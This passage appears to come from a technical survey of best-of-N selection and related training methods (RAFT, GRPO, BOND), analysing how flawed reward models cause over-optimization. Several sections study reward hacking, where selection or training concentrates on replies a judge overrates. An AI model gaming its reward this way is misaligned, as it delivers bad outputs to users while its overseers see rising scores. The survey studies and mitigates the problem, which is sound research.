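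The AIME test shows how much this assumption matters. With 16 samples per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base produced at least one correct answer for 30.0% of the problems. Voting, which returns the most common answer, solved only 16.7%, less than the 19.3% that the trained model solved in a single attempt. On the 2023 problems, voting did slightly worse than taking one sample at random. Voting fails when the same wrong answer comes up more often than the right one, which is common on hard problems.

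A selector with a reliable verifier can get close to the pass@k figures. The help desk has no such verifier for the quality of its advice, so it can return a bad reply even when its samples include a good one.

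## What happens when the judge is imperfect

A flawed judge can miss a good reply, and it can also make the help desk's service worse as N grows. If a reward model overrates some rare kind of bad reply, drawing more samples makes that kind more likely to turn up and be selected. This is called over-optimization, and it affects selection as well as training.

### How more samples can make the result worse

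Suppose 10% of the assistant's replies are good, and the judge correctly scores them 1. Another 89.9% are bad, and the judge correctly scores them 0. The remaining 0.1% open by confidently suggesting a wrong next step, such as following a link to a settings page that doesn't exist. Their true reward is 0, but the judge scores them 2.

Best-of-N returns a good reply when the batch contains at least one good reply and no overrated ones:

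P(good reply) = 0.999^N − 0.899^N

| N | Judge's average score | Good replies returned | Overrated replies returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.83 | 80% | 1.6% |
| 44 | 1.03 | 95% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 1.10 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 37% | 63% |

The judge rates 99.9% of replies correctly, yet quality peaks at 44 samples and then falls. Beyond about 2,300 samples, selection gives worse replies than a single draw. The judge's average score rises throughout, so a firm that watched only the scores would see steady improvement. If one reply in a hundred were overrated, quality would peak at 23 samples, where only 73% of the selected replies would be good.

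### How much a flawed judge must cost

Huang and colleagues analyse this problem in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. An algorithm can draw replies to a prompt and see the judge's score and the generator's probability for each, but it never sees the true reward. They measure the judge's quality by its mean squared error on the generator's ordinary replies:

ε² = E[(r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))²], with y drawn from π₀

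Here r̂ is the judge's score and r is the true reward. An error that is small on ordinary replies can be much larger on the replies an algorithm returns, because selection can concentrate on the judge's mistakes. The possible increase depends on coverage. Foster and colleagues used the largest ratio between the wanted distribution and the generator, while Huang and colleagues use the average ratio for a target distribution q:

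C = E[q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], with y drawn from q

The judge's average error on replies drawn from q is at most √(C × ε²). No algorithm can avoid a loss of about this size in the worst case. For any algorithm and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a combination of true reward, judge and target for which

shortfall in true reward ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With rewards between 0 and 1, a typical error of 0.02 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.05. More samples don't help, because the same scores are compatible with different true rewards.

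Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. It makes no reply more than N times as likely, so its own average ratio is at most N, and the judge's average error on the returned replies is at most √(N × ε²). For rewards between 0 and 1, this leads to a guarantee with two parts, up to constants:

shortfall ≤ C × log(1/ε²) / N + √(N × ε²)

The first part shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good sample. The second part grows, because a larger batch also contains more samples that the judge scores wrongly. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth can occur by constructing problems with good coverage on which best-of-N loses about √(N × ε²). They also show that for any N a developer chooses, there is a problem on which the shortfall is around ε^(2/3). For an ε of 0.001, that is about 0.01, while the best possible shortfall is on the order of 0.001.

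The loss can't grow forever, because with enough samples best-of-N will always return the output the judge scores highest. Aminian and colleagues derive a bound that levels off accordingly. It depends on the judge's largest error on any reply and on how rarely the generator produces the best outputs. The bound will usually be too large to be informative for long replies, because any particular long reply is extremely unlikely.

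Best-of-N has a much better guarantee when the largest coverage ratio is close to the average. On a maths test where every correct answer counts equally, the two ratios are equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

### The pessimistic rule

Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that limits how strongly a high score can influence the choice. It has four steps:

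1. Draw N replies and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over these replies equals a chosen number β.
3. Go through a second batch of N replies and accept each with probability max(0, score − λ) / (R − λ), where R is the highest possible score. Return the first reply accepted.
4. If the rule accepts none of them, return one further draw.

A larger β makes the rule more cautious. In the help-desk example, a β of 0.1 puts the cut-off at about 0.02. With enough samples, the rule then returns a good reply 98% of the time, after examining about 20 candidates on average in the third step. Drawing a larger batch doesn't reduce this success rate, but a β of 0.01 would lower it to 89%, so the firm still has to choose β.

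The rule approximates the exact solution of a training objective that penalizes the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence rises in direct proportion to the average ratio C, so the objective penalizes the quantity that magnifies the judge's errors. With the right β, the rule matches the lower bound up to a constant, but that β depends on the judge's error and on coverage, which a developer rarely knows. The rule also needs somewhat more samples than best-of-N, on the order of 1/ε compared with 1/ε^(2/3).

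The framework provides the generator's probabilities, but the rule as written uses only samples and scores, so the help-desk firm could use it through an ordinary API.

To test the rule, Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 replies per problem from small open models and repeatedly selected from random subsets. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy when selecting from 8,192 replies, compared with taking a single sample.

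| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Mistral-7B, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With OASST, the smallest of the four reward models, best-of-N improved accuracy at first, but as N grew, accuracy fell below that of a single sample. The pessimistic rule avoided this decline. With ArmoRM, the largest, best-of-N still gave large gains at 8,192 samples and clearly beat the pessimistic rule on Mistral-7B. Replacing a poor reward model therefore made much more difference than changing the selection rule.

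The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the table shows that rule with its best β but best-of-N with a fixed, very large N. With a well-chosen N, the two performed similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the test problems being scored yes or no, a case where their theory predicts best-of-N does well.

### A different measure of success

Sriraman and Block (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) evaluate best-of-N more favourably by changing two assumptions. They measure success by win rate instead of average true reward, and they measure the judge's quality by how often it picks the wrong winner between two ordinary replies. If the judge rates the two replies equal but the true reward does not, or the reverse, that counts as half an error. In the help-desk example, this pairwise error is about 0.0011.

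They make the second change because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, which squared error doesn't measure. When many replies are almost equally good, a judge can have a tiny squared error and still order them badly.

Under these assumptions, the shortfall in win rate again has two parts. One is at most about the pairwise error times N and a logarithmic factor. The other is the share of the target distribution that would stay out of reach even if selection could make every reply about N times as likely. Sriraman and Block prove a matching lower bound for every algorithm in the same framework, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

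The two papers are compatible because the hard cases for average reward involve rare replies with very high true rewards, which hardly affect win rate. Suppose the top 10% of replies have a true reward of 0.1, except for one in 10,000 with a reward of 1. A selector that returns an ordinary member of the top 10% gets a tenth of the possible reward but has a 95% win rate.

The best measure for the help desk depends on how much its mistakes cost. Win rate counts a reply that wrongly promises a refund the same as one that is slightly less clear than its rival, so it is better for comparing two writing styles than for finding rare, expensive mistakes.

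The guarantee is also weak for realistic judges. If the pairwise error is 5%, then 16 times the error is 0.8, and the win rate can't exceed 1. The reward model in the 2020 summarization study disagreed with labellers in about a third of comparisons, partly because the labellers' choices were noisy. The theorem shows that no other algorithm has a much better worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that best-of-16 will work well with such a judge.

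Large N still causes over-optimization under this measure. Sriraman and Block remove it by returning a random reply from the top-scoring 1/M of the batch. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, the selector picks at random from the 100 top-scoring replies. In the help-desk example, this returns a good reply about 96% of the time, compared with 37% for best-of-1,000. As the batch grows further, the rate approaches 99%, because selection can make an overrated reply at most about ten times as likely. Sriraman and Block also prove that, by win rate, the pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse than this one.

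The random choice doesn't remove the need for tuning. With M = 100, the share of good replies would approach only 90%, and with M = 1,000 almost every reply returned would be overrated. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice when a developer doesn't need performance to hold up as N grows.

### Choosing N and softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to limit N. A firm can draw a large batch of replies to each of a few hundred past messages, have people rate them, and use the ratings to simulate best-of-N at different values of N. This requires only outputs, scores and human time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for choosing between reward models without training anything. But the best N for the average message may be wrong for a particular one, because the best N depends on how often the generator produces good and overrated replies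 to that message.

Soft best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(r̂/β), also weakens the judge's influence. Aminian and colleagues tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies from a small open model, with another language model used in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. The effect was small, with harmlessness scores staying roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. With a strong reward model, scores rose much further.

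Softening helps less when the judge gives bad replies very high scores, because the weights grow exponentially with the score. The table gives the share of good replies in the help-desk example when overrated replies score 2, as before, and when they score 1.1. All rules except best-of-44 have unlimited samples.

| Selection rule | Overrated replies score 2 | Overrated replies score 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
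| Best-of-44 | 95% | 95% |
| Soft best-of-N with the best β | 63% | 98% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.1 | 98% | 99% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 99% | 99% |

The size of the judge's mistake matters a great deal to soft selection, but not to best-of-N or the random choice.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust the selector's caution for each prompt according to how the highest scores are distributed. They argue that if top scores are rare, the selector should favour them strongly, since it might otherwise miss an outstanding reply. They recommend more caution when many replies score close to the maximum, because strong selection would then add more risk than benefit.

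Their method rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1, then estimates the density near the top from the K highest scores:

κ = average of ln[(1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍j₎)] over the K highest scores r₍j₎

Here r₍K+1₎ is the next score down. If each of the top replies is twice as close to the maximum as that one, κ is ln 2, or 0.69. The method turns κ into a number α between 1 and 2, using α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a typical value across prompts. It then picks one of the candidates at random with these weights:

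weight = [1 + (α − 1) × r̂/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

The constant λ controls the strength of selection. As α approaches 1, the weights become the exponential ones of soft best-of-N, while at α = 2 they rise only linearly with the score. With λ = 0.1, a reply scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of a reply scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, 2.9 times at α = 1.5, and 1.8 times at α = 2.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small open models, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. As N grew, accuracy with best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically rose and then fell. The pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic rule and avoided the later decline. The pessimistic rule may have done worse partly because Hsu and colleagues left out the cut-off that Huang and colleagues subtract from each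 score. Without that cut-off, mediocre replies keep a substantial chance of being selected.

Best-of-Tails needs only outputs and scores, so the help-desk firm could use it. But its estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples, and it adds two settings to tune. It also relies only on the judge's scores, and many scores near the maximum could mean either that the judge is overrating replies or that the message is easy and most replies are good.

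### Combining several judges

A firm can average the scores of several reward models, which requires nothing more from the generator but multiplies the computation needed for judging. If four models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a version of this for the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective. As the number of independently trained reward models n grows, the true reward approaches what their long-run average score would achieve, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. If that average equals the true reward, the damage from the flawed judges disappears as n grows, but if all the models overrate the same replies, the ensemble will overrate them too.

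The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share mistakes, because developers often train them all from the same base model. *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the theorem to explain this finding. For the help desk, five reward models that all give higher scores to confident openings would be little better than one. A script that checks whether the link works would catch a mistake that all five share.

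The theorem's guarantee is also weak under strong optimization, because its error bound contains a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute score. With R = 1 and β = 0.25, that is nearly 12,000, so the guarantee could require an impractical number of reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles.

### Declining to return a reply

If every candidate is bad, the best response may be to return none of them. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) shows that the risk of accepting a bad reply also grows with N. The paper uses the reward model with an "outside option" described earlier, where a score above zero means a reply is good enough. On 1,000 film-review prompts, the number of bad replies selected with a score above zero rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though average quality improved.

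The increase comes from prompts on which the generator almost always fails. Suppose each bad reply has a 5% chance of scoring above zero by mistake. With 16 bad replies, the chance that at least one does so is 56%. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold τ as N grows, so that this chance stays at 5%:

F(τ)^N = F(0)

F(s) is the share of replies to difficult prompts that score s or less. With F(0) = 0.95 and N = 16, the threshold must exclude all but the top 0.3% of these replies. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four samples to 0.75 for 32. Drawing two batches of 16 with these thresholds reduced accepted bad replies from 210 to 63, while the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1.

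This was a small test, using a generator with 270 million parameters and a sentiment classifier in place of human judges. The method needs no access to the generator beyond its outputs, but it requires new preference data in which people can reject every option. A help desk could pass rejected messages to a staff member.

A threshold helps with random errors in the scores, but not when the judge gives its highest scores to a particular kind of bad reply. In the earlier example, raising the threshold above 1 would reject every good reply and accept only the overrated ones.

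### Whether gradient training is more vulnerable

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the standard early comparison of best-of-N and reinforcement learning. As Aminian and colleagues summarize it, the true reward improved in a similar way under both methods as the KL divergence grew, but optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model could make outputs worse with either one.

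The case that selection is safer than gradient training rests mostly on theory, because later work has explained the decline better than it has compared the two methods. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true reward inevitably falls when a flawed score is optimized aggressively. Huang, Aminian, Hsu and their colleagues compared selection rules with each other in their experiments, but not with gradient training. Apple's frontier experiment included both methods but did not test reward hacking.

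In theory, a finite N limits how much selection can amplify the judge's mistakes. Best-of-16 can make an overrated reply at most 16 times as likely, so a mistake that affects one reply in a thousand can affect at most 1.6% of the replies returned. Training has no such limit. In the help-desk example, the model that maximizes the judge's score returns an overrated reply every time, and without a penalty, each training step can bring the trained model closer to that one.

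A KL penalty limits how much a judge's errors can change the output, but the limit can be very loose. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that these errors multiply each reply's probability in the ideal solution by e^(error/β), before rescaling. Overrating a reply by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 1, by 55 at β = 0.25 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Even at the same KL divergence, training can exploit a judge's rare mistake more than selection can. A trained model with the same divergence as best-of-16 could return the one-in-a-thousand kind of reply up to 36% of the time, because the divergence limits the average change across replies, not the change for each one. Training can also carry a mistake from one prompt to another. If confident but wrong openings earn high scores on a few prompts, the model may learn to use them everywhere, while best-of-N selects separately for each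 prompt.

But the limit applies only to how much selection multiplies the rate of a mistake, so a mistake that is already common can end up in most of the returned replies. If the judge overrates 5% of the replies, best-of-16 will return one of them 56% of the time. The original rate may be high if the provider has already trained the assistant against a reward model with the same weakness. Even the one-in-a-thousand mistake would appear about 16,000 times in a million messages with best-of-16, compared with about 1,000 times with single samples.

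Developers who train the model can also add limits of their own, by stopping a run when human ratings start to fall or by collecting new ratings of the model's current outputs and retraining the judge on them. At the help desk, the finite-N argument favours selection as long as N is small and the judge's worst mistakes are rare in ordinary replies. The firm can check this by having people read a sample of the highest-scoring replies.

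## Training a model on the selected samples

A developer who can train a model can apply best-of-N in advance by sampling replies to past messages, keeping the best and fine-tuning the model on them. The model then gives a better reply in a single attempt.

### How RAFT works

RAFT is the simplest method of this kind. The first version of the paper by Dong and colleagues describes a loop of four steps:

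1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate one reply to each.
2. Score every reply with the reward model.
3. Keep a fixed share of the replies, those with the highest scores in the whole batch.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replies by ordinary supervised learning, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

Ranking replies across a batch can select for easy prompts instead of good replies. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so they may not be comparable between prompts. If replies to password questions score two points higher than replies to billing questions, most of the selected replies will be about passwords. The later version avoids this by generating K replies to each prompt and keeping the best one.

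Suppose the help-desk firm trains its own model, which initially also follows the house rule in 10% of its replies. With K = 8, 57% of the winning replies comply. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would comply 57% of the time, and a second perfect round would raise this to 99.9%. In practice, each round of training achieves only part of this gain.

### RAFT compared with PPO

In the first version, Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to continue IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to real text. Once the reward passed a certain level, the model's writing became less fluent and less varied, so they allowed perplexity to rise by at most 5%.

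| Model | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B before training | 0.10 | 9.5 |
| After RAFT | 0.43 | 9.9 |
| After PPO | 1.03 | 9.9 |

The paper presents RAFT as more efficient than PPO because its reward rose faster for the same amount of computation. It also presents RAFT as more stable, since PPO failed to converge at RAFT's learning rate in more than ten rounds of experiments. The PPO result therefore comes from a higher learning rate. The paper claims that RAFT has a better trade-off between reward and perplexity when the learning rate is small, but in the table RAFT gained only about a third as much reward as PPO at the same perplexity. At a higher learning rate, RAFT's trade-off was worse than PPO's.

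Dong and colleagues report a stronger result in the later version, where they started from a LLaMA-7B model already fine-tuned on good answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations with human preferences. RAFT with K = 32 raised the model's average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, while PPO reached 2.08 with slightly worse perplexity. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's reply 66 times and PPO's 14 times, with 20 ties. RAFT's lead was smaller, 44 to 32, against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty.

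This comparison also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest fixed. Dong and colleagues trained the whole model with RAFT but used LoRA with PPO, which ran out of memory when it trained all the weights. RAFT's lower memory use is still a real advantage.

In the same experiments, training captured only part of the benefit of best-of-N. At a temperature of 0.85, the best of eight replies from the starting model had an average reward of 2.91. After RAFT with K = 8 finished, a single reply from the trained model averaged 2.18. With K = 32 and a temperature of 1, the figures were 3.43 and 2.29. The figures in each pair may come from different sets of prompts, but the gap is large. A customer who could afford eight samples would have got a higher average reward by picking the best of eight from the starting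 model than by taking one from the trained model.

### What the discarded replies contain

RAFT throws away every losing reply, while PPO and GRPO use them to make similar replies less likely. How much this costs is less obvious than it looks. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, describe RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, in which winners have a reward of 1 and losers a reward of 0. Subtracting a constant b from every reward would give the losers a negative score, but it would not change the average gradient:

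E[(r − b) × gradient of log π] = E[r × gradient of log π] − b × E[gradient of log π]

The last term is zero because the probabilities of all replies always add up to one. With unlimited samples, a fresh batch for every step and a yes-or-no reward, discarding the rejected replies would therefore lose nothing.

Real batches are small, so it matters how a method treats the bad samples. Suppose ten replies to a message are equally likely, and a batch of four contains one good reply and three bad ones. Suppose also that an update makes the good reply 2.7 times as likely as each of the six replies outside the batch. With RAFT, all nine other replies fall from 10% to 8.5%, including any good ones among the six. With GRPO, the three bad replies fall to 6.6% and the six outside the batch fall only to 9.2%. These figures rely on the simplifying assumption that training can adjust the probability of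 each reply separately. After many rounds, RAFT concentrates probability on the good replies it happened to sample early, and the model's output becomes less varied.

### Two tests with different results

Two teams compared RAFT with GRPO on mathematics, where a verifier can check the answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that RAFT performed nearly as well as GRPO. *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) found that RAFT ruined one of the three models tested. The table gives each team's average accuracy in per cent, over three tests for the first team and five for the second.

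| Team and model | Before training | RAFT | RAFT++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 13.1 | 25.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.8 | 8.7 | – | 25.6 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.8 | 36.0 | – | 37.3 |
| Carrino and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 17.2 | 19.0 | – | 20.1 |

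The starting figure for Llama-3.2-1B is the average of its five test scores, since the 13.4 that Carrino and colleagues print doesn't match them.

RAFT++ adds two techniques from PPO to RAFT. Developers usually update a model several times on one batch of replies, so after the first update, the replies come from an older version of the model. RAFT++ corrects for this by using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It also caps the ratio, so once a token has become 20% more likely, the batch no longer pushes its probability up. Using the ratio without the cap did worse than plain RAFT.

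RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++, and once it was low, the model rarely tried new lines of reasoning. When they raised the cap from 20% to 28% on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and later results were better.

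However, losing replies are not always useful. Xiong and colleagues also trained with plain REINFORCE, giving correct replies a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dropping the prompts on which every reply was wrong improved results more than any other change they tried. GRPO already ignores such prompts, and they conclude that this filtering explains most of its advantage over plain REINFORCE. A version of REINFORCE that drops both the all-wrong and all-right prompts scored 56.4 on the Qwen model, level with GRPO.

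Carrino and colleagues go further and conclude that negative feedback is indispensable. When they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters using RAFT, both the reward and the length of its replies collapsed within the first 20 steps. They attribute this to the lack of negative feedback, which let the model settle on trivial short answers. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 14.1% on GSM8K, but only from 40.6% to 39.7% on MMLU-STEM, a test of science and mathematics knowledge. The model seems to have kept its knowledge but stopped working through problems.

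Several differences between the two tests could explain the contrast:

- Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems and allowed replies of up to 4,096 tokens. Carrino and colleagues used 1,800 grade-school problems and a limit of 512 tokens. A tight limit cuts off long solutions, so the winners tend to be short.
- Carrino and colleagues gave 0.1 points for correct formatting and 1 point for a correct answer. If all eight replies to a prompt are wrong, the best of them may be a well-formatted wrong answer, and RAFT as they describe it would train on that.
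- Their models were smaller, and they trained them with LoRA.
- Two of RAFT's inventors led the work by Xiong and colleagues, who tuned the settings of every algorithm for its best performance.

The missing cap on updates is a less likely cause. Carrino and colleagues also ran a version of GRPO that kept the cap and the KL penalty but ignored below-average replies, and the 0.5B model still fell to 17.0. Plain RAFT also worked without a cap in the first test.

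One of their results also counts against the stricter conclusion. They trained the 0.5B model with REINFORCE on raw rewards, which are never negative, so the training never directly discourages a reply, and accuracy rose to 22.6. On the 1.5B model, the same method lowered accuracy from 32.8 to 30.9, while RAFT raised it. Neither team varied the possible causes one at a time, so the collapse of the 0.5B model remains unexplained. On the other four models, plain RAFT scored one to four points below GRPO.

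### Easy prompts supply most of the winners

Keeping every correct reply creates a milder version of the problem with batch ranking, because the model trains mostly on messages it can already answer. If the firm draws eight replies to each message, a message with a 90% success rate supplies about seven training examples on average, and one with a 10% success rate supplies fewer than one.

Yao and colleagues correct this by drawing more replies to harder prompts. Their method, GVM, first draws a small number of replies to each prompt to estimate two quantities, the success rate p and the typical size G of the gradient from a correct reply. It then divides the sampling budget in proportion to

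G / √(p + α / p^(β−1))

The term with α and β reduces the budget for prompts that the model almost never solves, since those samples would mostly be wasted. If this term is negligible and the gradients are equal, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets three times as many samples as one with a 90% success rate. The easier prompt then supplies three times as many correct replies as the harder one, instead of the nine times it would supply if both got the same number of samples.

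Adding GVM to RAFT++ on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B cut the number of updates needed to reach a given accuracy to between a quarter and a half, and raised the final average over five mathematics tests from 36.4% to 39.6%. On the 7B model, the final scores were almost the same, at 49.1% with and without GVM. GVM also helped GRPO, so uneven sampling is a weakness of both RAFT and GRPO. Without GVM, RAFT++ matched GRPO on the 7B model and scored 1.7 points lower on the 1.5B model, which agrees with the earlier result of Xiong and colleagues.

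### When fine-tuning needs fewer examples than selection

A firm with a limited budget for human work can spend it on writing good replies for fine-tuning, or on marking sampled replies as good or bad to train a judge for best-of-N. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in theory. In its model, a reply is a string of T bits, scored 1 or 0 on either the whole string or only its last bit, as when a test checks only the final answer.

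Suppose first that some model in the class the developer can train would reproduce the example replies exactly. Fine-tuning on n examples then has a shortfall, up to constants, of at most

d × log T / n

where d measures how complex the class of models is. For best-of-N with a judge trained on n marked replies, when only the last bit counts, the corresponding limit is

d × T × log n / (n × −log(1 − α))

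Here α is the coverage, the lowest chance on any prompt that one sample is good. For replies of T = 1,000 steps, log T is about 7, while the limit for best-of-N contains a factor of 1,000. This dependence on T can be unavoidable, because a judge trained only on whether the final answer was right has to reconstruct all the steps that lead to it. If the score depends on the whole reply, the factor T shrinks to log T and best-of-N's disadvantage is much smaller. Poor coverage also raises the limit for best-of-N. At 10% coverage, the factor −log(1 − α) is about 0.1, which makes the limit roughly ten times as large.

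Best-of-N can outperform fine-tuning when no model in the class reproduces the examples exactly. Somerstep and colleagues construct a case in which some available model always gets the last bit right, but fine-tuning picks one that always gets it wrong, no matter how many examples it has. Fine-tuning fails here partly because it gives every token equal weight, even if only the last one counts. It also trains the model to continue from correct text, whereas in use the model has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Best-of-N still earns some reward here if coverage is adequate.

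Best-of-N can also outperform fine-tuning when a perfect model is available but the example replies differ from what that model would write. In another constructed case, fine-tuning needs a number of examples proportional to the length of the reply to do better than a coin toss, while the number that best-of-N needs doesn't depend on length.

Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model class can represent the desired behaviour and best-of-N when it can't. They expect fine-tuning to improve relative to best-of-N as models become more expressive, especially on long replies. Their theorems don't settle whether this holds for RAFT. The setting in which they favour fine-tuning has exactly one correct reply per prompt, while the samples RAFT selects usually include many different ones. On the other hand, RAFT trains a model on its own text, which should reduce the mismatch between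 training and use.

### Imitating the best-of-N distribution

The distribution of best-of-N's output has an exact formula, so a developer can also train a model to match it. *BOND*, from Google DeepMind, measures the mismatch with the KL divergence in both directions.

*BOND* trains a model π to match π_N, the distribution of replies that best-of-N returns, by minimizing a weighted average of two KL divergences. The first, KL(π_N ‖ π), penalizes the model for giving too little probability to replies that best-of-N would return. Minimizing it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-N samples, as in RAFT, and produces a model that covers all the good replies but may spread its probability too widely. The second, KL(π ‖ π_N), penalizes the model for writing replies that best-of-N would rarely return. Minimizing it requires a policy gradient, with the logarithm of the share of replies that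 a given reply beats as the reward. Minimizing only the second can make the model collapse onto a few replies.

A large N makes the target expensive to sample from. *BOND* avoids this by repeating a small selection step, because taking the best of N from a model that already produces best-of-N output is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. Four perfect rounds of best-of-2 therefore give best-of-16. The practical algorithm, J-BOND, works as follows:

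1. Generate one reply from the current model and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated copy of it.
2. Fine-tune the current model on the better of the two anchor replies.
3. Give the current model's own reply a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor replies, and 0 otherwise. Apply a policy gradient with this reward.
4. Move the anchor's weights slightly towards the current model's, by 2% of the distance in the main experiment, and repeat.

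The constant makes the reward correct on average for a reply of median quality. Such a reply scores below both anchor replies a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −2.77/4, or −0.69, which is the logarithm of one half.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four penalty strengths. The comparison used the same reward model as the training, so it has the same limitation as Apple's test of best-of-N. Google used J-BOND to train models including Gemma 1.1.

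Repeated rounds also remove the protection that a small N gives against a flawed judge. In the earlier help-desk example, the judge overrated one reply in a thousand. Best-of-16 returns such a reply 1.6% of the time, and so would a model trained with four perfect rounds of best-of-2. After ten perfect rounds, the model would imitate best-of-1,024 and produce an overrated reply 64% of the time. RAFT's rounds also compound, and three perfect ones with K = 8 amount to best-of-512. *BOND* conjectures that a reward based on rank makes its method less prone to reward hacking, but the developer still has to decide when to stop.

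Two other methods from 2024 have the same target. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, fine-tunes on the best of N replies and also applies a preference loss like DPO's to the best and the worst, so it learns from the worst reply too, which RAFT would discard. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change to aspects of the replies that the reward did not target. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) minimizes only the second of *BOND*'s two divergences. It describes J-BOND's estimate of a reply's rank as crude, a tradeoff accepted in exchange for shorter training.

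### Training a model that will still be sampled

Selection can also be applied to the trained model's replies. If the firm's model had learned to imitate best-of-16 perfectly, taking the best of four of its replies would be equivalent to taking the best of 64 from the original model. In practice the gain may be smaller, because training on selected replies makes the model's replies more alike and leaves less variety to choose from.

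More recent work trains the model for the later selection step. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, an overview from November 2026, calls this inference-aware fine-tuning. The training objective applies to the reply that best-of-N returns rather than to a single sample.

The best model for one attempt can differ from the best model for several. Suppose one troubleshooting step solves 60% of customers' problems, another solves the remaining 40%, and nothing in a customer's message shows which is needed. A model that always suggests the first step succeeds 60% of the time, however many replies the firm draws. A model that suggests the first step in 60% of its replies and the second in 40% succeeds 52% of the time in one attempt, but 76% of the time when a reliable judge picks the better of two replies. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), models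 trained this way learn to mix their best responses with more varied ones as N grows.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make best-of-N worse at large N. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses this by replacing the usual objective with max@k, the expected highest reward among k samples, and deriving a policy gradient for it. In tests on programming tasks, this improved results under best-of-N. The method depended on graded rewards, which a firm with only a pass-or-fail check would not have.

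### Using a closed model as the teacher

The help-desk firm can also use the best replies from the assistant it rents (the teacher) to train a smaller model of its own (the student).

Dong and colleagues tested a version of this with two open models. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own selected replies and, separately, on selected replies from the stronger LLaMA-7B:

| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Average reward |
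|---|---|
| Before training | −1.23 |
| Trained on its own winners | 0.21 |
| Trained on LLaMA-7B's winners | 0.74 |

The student needed only the teacher's text, so the same procedure would work with a teacher available only through an API. The student learned more from the teacher's samples than from its own, but it remained far below the 2.33 that LLaMA-7B reached after its own RAFT training. A teacher can also supply answers that the student would almost never sample, as in the distillation experiments by Yue and colleagues.

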